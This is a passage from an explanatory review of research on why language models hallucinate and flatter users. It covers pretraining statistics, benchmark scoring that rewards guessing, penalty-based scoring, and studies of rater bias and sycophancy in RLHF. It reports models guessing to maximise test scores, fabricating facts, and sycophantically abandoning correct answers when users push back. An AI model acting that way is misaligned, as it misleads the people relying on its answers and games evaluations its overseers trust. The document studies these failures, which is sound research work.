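Hu and colleagues still describe the effect of RLHF on hallucination as debated, citing InstructGPT's gains on one side and critics' concern about answers that merely sound plausible on the other. They also note a turn towards reinforcement learning that explicitly penalises hallucination or rewards truthful abstention. This approach is consistent with both Schulman's view that reinforcement is the right tool and the critics' view that general approval is the wrong thing to reinforce.

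Their own experiment complicates the division into questions a model can answer and questions it can't. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact to each that ruled out one of the pair, and asked models to choose between them. In one example, the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which rules out Albert Einstein and leaves the physicist Edward Witten. Models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Many of the mistakes came from models that answered correctly when asked separately whether each scientist had won the prize. When the prompt included full profiles of both candidates, the errors nearly disappeared.

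A model that fails in this way has the knowledge but doesn't use it, so teaching it to say "I don't know" would be the wrong fix. Reinforcement could still help by rewarding answers that use what the model knows. The experiment can't show whether RLHF caused or reduced these errors, because it didn't compare models before and after RLHF.

### Scoring a made-up answer

Schulman's argument holds only if made-up answers get low scores, which depends on the share of false answers that raters catch. But the questions on which a model most needs to learn to abstain, such as when a small-town library opened, tend to be obscure to raters too. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge. This keeps uninformed verdicts out of the data, but it also leaves the reward model with fewer examples of the questions on which models make up answers.

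Showing raters the evidence is one way around this. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and collect quotations to support its answers. Raters saw the quotations with each answer, so even those who didn't know the subject could judge whether the sources supported it. In 2022, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained GopherCite to support its answers with word-for-word quotations, and asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On a set of factual questions, 80% of its answers met both criteria, rising to 90% when the system skipped the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

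Quotations make the rater's job much easier, but they change it to checking whether a passage supports the answer. Menick and colleagues cautioned that a supported claim can still be false.

The reward model then has to apply the raters' standard to answers that no rater has seen. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train language models of every size, up to 175 billion. The reward model probably stored fewer facts than the largest model it scored. Such a reward model might still learn that exact opening dates for small-town libraries are often invented, and give them lower scores. But if it hasn't learned when a particular library opened, it will lower the score of a correct "1911" along with the wrong guesses.

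## The case that fabrication comes from pretraining and test scoring

Schulman and Goldberg argue that imitation teaches models to make things up. Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, trace the problem to pretraining, one stage earlier. On their account, a pretrained model would invent the opening date of a small-town library even if every sentence in its training text were true and no rater had yet written or compared an answer. Later training could correct this, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward fabrication. The argument appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and Nature published a version in 2026.

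In the first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why a pretrained model makes things up

The core idea is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will write some false ones.

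To make this exact, divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Then set a quiz. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

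$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items it marks wrongly.

In the proof, a model can misclassify a statement in two ways. If it marks an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it will sometimes write it. If it marks a valid statement as invalid, it gives that statement too little probability, and the missing probability must be on other statements. Other rejected valid statements can hold little of it, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. Most of it is therefore on errors, unless the model has moved it to statements that it accepts. The term $\delta$ accounts for that exception by measuring the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

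Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date counts for half the quiz, so its error rate on the quiz is 50%. No date passes the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date would be wrong.

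The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The bound is also useful only when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. It is of little use for true-or-false questions, for which they prove a separate result.

The most important assumption is that $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so. If a model gave its accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up together would make the model fit the text better, and training should find such a simple improvement. They describe $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration, but a small $\delta$ is a weaker requirement than calibration in the usual sense, because $\delta$ compares totals at a single threshold.

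A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. It gives this answer far more often than people write it, so its $\delta$ is large and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to anything neither can answer.

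### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training data. If 20% of the training examples concern a person whose birthday appears exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Singletons, the birthdays that appear only once in the training text, show how much the model has missed, though it may well have memorised the singletons themselves. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that had turned up only once. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large body of text concern people who appear once, then about a fifth of further mentions will concern people who haven't appeared at all. When asked about those people, the model can only guess or abstain, and a model that follows the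 statistics of its training text will mostly guess, because people who write about birthdays usually state them.

With $N$ training examples, the full bound for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term shrinks slowly. If $s$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and a hundred million guarantee 18%. "About 20%" is therefore a statement about very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly $s$, so the bound can't be improved by much.

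This error rate is an average that weights each question by how often its subject appears in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears very often, and large models seldom get it wrong. A user who asks mainly about obscure people would see a much higher error rate.

The result doesn't cover widespread errors that a model copies from its sources, such as the Galileo legend. Kalai and colleagues class these as "garbage in, garbage out". They also attribute some errors to models that are a poor fit for the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D. A model that can't spell out a word needs a better method, because abstaining would only hide the weakness.

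### Why later training leaves the problem in place

If hallucination is unavoidable only in pretrained models, post-training should be able to stop it. Kalai and colleagues think the main obstacle is how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability $p$ then earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing, even when $p$ is 1%.

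"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, covering science questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Web search leaves a model with fewer gaps in its knowledge, but when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

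The argument is weakest in explaining how tests affect models. A public test isn't a training signal, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in a plain-language summary of their paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Any effect has to come through developers, who presumably choose training methods and release candidates partly by their scores. That is plausible, but the preprint contains a mathematical argument and a survey of tests, and doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from test scoring. Vempala, presenting the work in a talk, called it "entirely theoretical". The link is much more direct when training itself uses a right-or-wrong reward, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often does.

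### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to take points off for errors and to tell the model how many. Each question would come with a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A guess then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point. With 40% confidence, a guess scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ on average, so the model should abstain. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, and the model should abstain even with 80% confidence, since a guess scores $0.8 - 1.8 = -1$ on average. Goldberg's scores of 1, 0 and −3 follow the same rule with $t = 0.75$. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years,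 the American SAT.

Researchers had already penalised errors in specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the penalties in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because a few extra tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They also want the prompt to state the confidence target, $t$. When the target is hidden, the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. Stating it makes one policy best at every target, which is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. They call this behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it without asking the model for a probability, by varying $t$ and checking whether the model's errors and abstentions change as they should.

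The summary by Kalai and colleagues compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the cautious model, but it is wrong nearly three times as often. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the cautious model ahead. At $t = 0.5$, the cautious model scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Even the cautious model isn't cautious enough by that standard, since it would have scored 0 by abstaining on every question. The comparison shows that accuracy scores can miss a large difference in error rates, but it doesn't show why o4-mini guessed, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess.

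### How often the leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has built a penalty of this kind into AA-Omniscience, a widely followed test. The firm gave much the same reason as Kalai and colleagues, that grading without a penalty encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Models must answer from memory, without search tools or documents (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$.

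The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, so a model that knows a great deal can have a high rate and still make few errors overall.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), even though only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how four of the leading models would do under a harsher penalty:

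| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score at $t=0.5$ | Score at $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |

Fable is far ahead when the penalty for an error is one point, but Argon is ahead when it is nine. This is the trade-off that Kalai and colleagues describe for tests with unstated targets. The last column is a little unfair to the models that abstained less, because they were not told about the nine-point penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

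An earlier comparison, made in September on the previous version of the test, had the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported accuracy of 50% for Argon and 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but with errors penalised, the two scored 42 and 43.

Artificial Analysis has since added the penalty to the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models. According to the index's methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses has a weight of 5%. For a model that gets half of the 3,000 questions right and abstains on the rest, one more right answer adds as much to the index as one more wrong answer subtracts, so guessing raises its score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies to only one part of the index. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions that counts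 for another 10%, still gives credit only for right answers.

### Whether the architecture makes fabrication unavoidable

In *Incentives or Ontology*, a reply to Kalai and colleagues, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that no change in scoring can stop models from fabricating. They argue that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, only extends patterns among tokens. It has no representation of what it knows, so it can't detect that a fact is missing or decline to answer without outside help. On this view, a model that invents a birthday isn't guessing, because it has no alternative.

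The Licensing Oracle is a separate module that checks a language model's claims and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. Its developers report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, and they take this as evidence that an outside check is necessary. The result is good evidence that an outside check can be sufficient, but to show that one is necessary, they would have to show that nothing else works.

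The AA-Omniscience figures are strong evidence against the claim that models can't decline to answer for good reason. Argon got 48% of the questions right and about 2% wrong, so about 96% of its complete answers were right. A model that abstained at random would need to get about 96% right when answering every question to match this, and no model on the test gets more than 79% right. Argon must therefore be abstaining mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov allow that a model can learn abstention as another text pattern. But if that pattern leads the model to abstain on the questions it can't answer, the model is doing what they say requires knowledge of its own limits.

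Guessing also varies a great deal where the architecture presumably varies little. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at its high reasoning setting and 4% at medium. DeepLearning.AI, which publishes *The Batch*, reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a rate of 88% on the earlier version of the test. That means it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Argon, with 50% accuracy and a rate of 15% on that version, answered about 7 or 8% wrongly. The two models could answer about the same number of questions and differed mainly in how often they guessed on the rest.

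These figures don't show how Google achieved the change. A separate checking module behind the company's interface would produce the same result, and would fit Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument well. None of these models has reached zero, so everything Artificial Analysis has measured is compatible with a modest version of their claim, that some fabrication will remain in any model of this kind.

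*Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that models have no reliable source of true statements and, separately, no internal representation of a statement as something that can be true or false. It agrees with Kalai and colleagues that perfect training data would not be enough, because the second problem would remain, but it proposes redesigning the lowest layer of the model to represent simple propositions directly. The low guessing rates are weaker evidence against this argument, since a model might lack propositions and still learn which questions it tends to get right, but they do make the redesign look less urgent.

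The same article discusses a mathematical proof that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. For any set of models, the proof constructs a standard of correctness that each model will violate somewhere. According to the article, the proof is valid but probably doesn't explain ordinary hallucinations, which occur on tasks unrelated to the self-reference the proof relies on. The proof also doesn't show how common the failures are, and infinitely many failures could still be too rare for any user to notice.

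Kalai and colleagues' theorem is broader than these claims because it doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. It would apply to any design that learned to match the distribution of human text. It is also narrower, because it stops applying once later training moves the model away from that distribution.

### How much blame is left for human feedback

This account partly supports critics of RLHF. According to this account, pretraining produces plausible falsehoods, and later training can reward a confident bluff over admitting uncertainty. Developers could fix much of this by changing what earns a reward.

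Unlike explanations based on human feedback, the one from Kalai and colleagues does not assume that raters like polish or assurance, because an exam with a perfect answer key produces the same bluffing. They also list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Critics complain that RLHF lacks a check against the facts. An answer key provides one, but right-or-wrong scoring acts like a rater who catches every false answer and never approves a hedged one, so the model learns to guess on everything. Checking answers against the facts will therefore not make them faithful unless the scoring also gives some credit for admitting ignorance.

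This account doesn't cover every failure. Its basic categories are right, wrong and "I don't know", so an answer with one false detail counts the same as one that is entirely invented. It also doesn't explain sycophancy. A model that drops a correct answer to suit the user doesn't lack knowledge, and a test with an answer key would mark the new answer wrong. If training taught the model to do this, the likelier source is feedback from people who preferred to hear that they were right.

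## Whether raters prefer pleasing answers to true ones

Feedback can teach a model to drop correct answers only if raters sometimes favour wrong ones. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether raters sometimes preferred wrong answers.

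### What predicted raters' choices

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are level. Sharma and colleagues then fitted the weights $\alpha_i$ in

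$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap written as a sum of contributions from named features. It predicted new choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

No feature changed the chance that raters would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs always had one of the strongest effects, although assertiveness had a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. With everything else equal, a six-point advantage means raters choose the answer 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24.

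Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user partly because users are often right, in which case agreeing with them is also accurate. The analysis controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it.

A second experiment avoided the problem by using only cases where the user was wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user and another explaining the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a brief denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. That comparison was uneven because the falsehood was a full paragraph and the denial a single sentence. The falsehood usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher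 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers, told not to look anything up, also judged each pair of paragraphs. They tended to prefer the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The test was hard for the raters because each false paragraph was the one that a different reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were not selected this way. But the raters were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, which is easier than judging replies to their own. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the 266 "misconceptions" may be true.

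### Errors that a confident tone hides

Raters can also reward a falsehood because they don't notice it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

They then gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the three researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals:

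| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. In the cautious answers, they reported 57% as many errors as the researchers did, compared with 21% in ordinary answers and 9% in authoritative ones. These ratios only roughly indicate the share of falsehoods that raters catch, partly because Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. But all three are below the 67% at which guessing and hedging won equal approval in the earlier example, and a more confident tone lowers the ratio further.

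The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, which at the typical hourly rate pays for less than three minutes of reading both answers and checking them for seven kinds of error.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. It isn't clear which causes which, since better answers may sound more assertive. But raters do seem to judge facts partly by their general impression of an answer. When Hosking and colleagues paired a question with an answer to a different one, crowdworkers marked the answer as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues found that evaluators also confused correctness with relevance, and relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser.

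### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta argued in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the usual account of sycophancy blames raters too broadly. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so it isn't sycophantic to agree with a user who correctly says that nobody knows for certain who invented the telescope.

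They used a version of Gemini to apply this to tens of thousands of conversations. It labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable. It also rates each answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer shows unwarranted agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

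They graded three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between two models' answers on an open website. Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, has raters in five countries who chose among four answers. Each margin below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less so. The last column does the same for unwarranted agreement:

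| | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin for unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly in cases where agreement is often appropriate. If so, the feedback pushes models somewhat towards sycophancy, but raters have no general preference for flattery.

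But the last column makes the bias look smaller than it is, because in 80% to 87% of pairs either both answers showed unwarranted agreement or neither did, so raters could not choose between them on that basis. Where only one answer showed it, raters chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. For agreeableness in general, the equivalent figures are 59%, 59% and 52%. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement hardly weakened when the agreement was unwarranted. In Community Alignment, raters showed no preference for the answer that avoided unwarranted agreement.

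Raters were better at rejecting the opposite mistake, wrongly contradicting the user. When only one of two answers did this, Chatbot Arena voters rejected it 74% of the time. A preference for truth and a preference for agreement both count against such an answer. When the user is wrong, the two preferences conflict, and in these data they nearly cancel out.

The margins also depend heavily on the kind of claim. When users made invalid moral claims, which include one-sided accounts of a dispute, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable in all three datasets, by 14.2, 14.5 and 4.1 points respectively. Some categories are small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any with more than 100 comparisons, and with so few, chance alone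 can shift a margin by more than ten points.

Community Alignment also shows the bias in some cases. Among its American raters, the preferred answer was 10.1 points more agreeable when the user had made an invalid factual claim, but 14.2 points less agreeable when the user had made a contested claim about themselves.

All these results depend on the grader. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers, but agreement was lower when two more models regraded many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs. Any two of the three models agreed 71% to 78% of the time on whether an answer showed unwarranted agreement, and only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer in a pair was more agreeable. The overall finding still held, since every grader rated the preferred answers more agreeable in every dataset.

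Random grading errors would tend to make the margins look smaller than they are. Misconceptions that the grader shares with the raters are a worse problem. If Gemini mistakenly labeled the Galileo legend valid, raters who rewarded agreement with the user would seem to have rewarded a correct answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these comparisons, so their margins measure only what raters preferred. Training can enlarge a small preference.

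### Agreement from rubrics and user profiles

The Meta researchers also looked for sources of sycophancy other than human raters, such as the rubric that a model judge follows. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

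Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a judge that followed each rubric, and trained it again with a judge that followed a rubric for the opposite value. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge emphasised the value, 36.9% when it suppressed the value, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Agreement was higher with emphasis than with suppression for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked these from 3,602 as likely to cause trouble. For 20 values chosen at random, it was higher for some and lower for others. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often real rubrics do.

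The largest effect came from adding a user profile to the prompt, without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 finished models about 3,300 messages, each written on behalf of a fictional user to draw unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect. When a long series of unrelated maths, science and coding questions separated the matching profile from the message, the increase shrank to 2.4 points.

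Real chat histories are less complete than these synthetic profiles, so the effect on real users is probably smaller. The experiment compared different contexts for the same models, so it doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause. Models may adapt to profiles so readily because they were trained on people's preferences.

### Whether raters know what they chose

All these analyses assume that a rater's choice expresses a definite preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested that assumption with an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that your choice has been swapped for another. Fifty online participants picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a new page. In four trials per participant, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

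One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Failing to notice the swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary, because participants may have forgotten what they chose. The swap came after the choice, and participants saw only one answer with no label, so they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some participants who reported nothing unusual gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A better sign of weak preferences is that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

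If raters often choose at random, the reward for flattery shrinks along with the reward for truth, so weak preferences do not imply a preference for pleasing answers. But noise may still favour superficial features. Wu trained reward models after swapping a growing share of the labels at random. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the correlation between reward and answer length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

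Systematic errors are harder to deal with because collecting more verdicts doesn't average them out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets was biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests shared working conditions as a possible cause, since they can give raters the same bias. Developers who check quality by measuring agreement between raters would then miss that bias.

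### When people judge answers about themselves

A hired rater has little at stake when judging an answer to someone else's question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they are likely to believe any mistakes those prompts contain.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Half were randomly assigned a version that treated their actions as justified, and the rest a version that treated them as unjustified. People given the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing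 to make amends. They described their version as "objective" or "fair" about as often as people given the critical one did.

The study compared the flattering model with one instructed to find the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might have preferred a balanced adviser to either. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so the flattering model may sometimes have been right. In a companion experiment, 804 people were asked to imagine being the author of a Reddit post whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They too rated the flattering answer 9% higher, which partly answers the objection about ambiguity. According to Lee's Korean-language essay *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), *Science* published a version of the research with 2,405 participants in March 2026.

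In an experiment that Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Hall and Hart assigned 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies. The popular model had much the same effect as the agreeable chatbot.

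### Which raters, instructions and questions produce the bias

Hall and Hart's results suggest that the same people would reward a chatbot that agrees with them if a developer asked whether they would use it again, but one that challenges them if asked whether they learned anything. Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more directly by collecting quality scores for the same answers from two groups. One group first checked each answer for specific errors, and its scores tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than the other group's. Asking raters to check for errors before scoring an answer therefore helps, although crowdworkers who had both that instruction and a search engine still missed most factual mistakes.

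Raters' preference for agreeable answers also depends on what the user seems to want. In Chatbot Arena, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 18.8 points when users made contested claims and seemed to want validation, but preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points when users were wrong but open to criticism. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in both cases, by 19.5 points in the first and 6.7 points in the second.

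The bias is therefore most likely when the rater is also the user, the developer asks only which answer is better, and the question is personal, moral or too hard to check. It is least likely when an independent rater has the time and instructions to check a factual claim. No experiment has varied all these conditions on the same set of answers, and the three datasets in the Meta study differ in their prompts and models as well as their raters. The high Chatbot Arena margin on invalid moral claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but it could also result from the kinds of disputes people bring to the site.

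## How training enlarges a small preference for agreement

When only one of two answers showed unwarranted agreement, raters in HH-RLHF chose it 58% of the time. How often a model trained on these choices agrees depends on how often the base model agreed and how strongly training optimises for reward, so its rate doesn't simply match the raters' 58%. Shapira and colleagues derived this relationship for the standard setup, in which a model maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model.

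### Reweighting answers by their reward

Take a user who is fairly sure that Galileo invented the telescope. Suppose the base model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70%. Let $k$ be $1/\beta$, the inverse of the drift penalty's coefficient, so that a larger $k$ means more optimisation pressure. The language model that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer the probability

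$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{k\,r}$ over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one.

If agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^k$, where $k$ is how strongly training favors higher reward. A model that agrees in 30% of its answers before training starts with odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. At $k=1$ the odds rise to 1.16, so the model agrees in 54% of its answers, and at $k=2$ they rise to 3.17, or 76%.

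A reward gap of one unit means that raters pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time, which is a strong bias. A 58% preference gives a gap of only 0.32, and at $k=1$ it would raise agreement from 30% to just 37%. But if $\beta$ is 0.1, then $k$ is 10 and the same slight preference raises agreement to 92%. These figures assume that every agreeing answer gets the same reward and that training runs to completion, though real training usually stops well before then.

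Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for any behaviour $g$, where $g$ is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{k\,r}\right)}{Z}.$$

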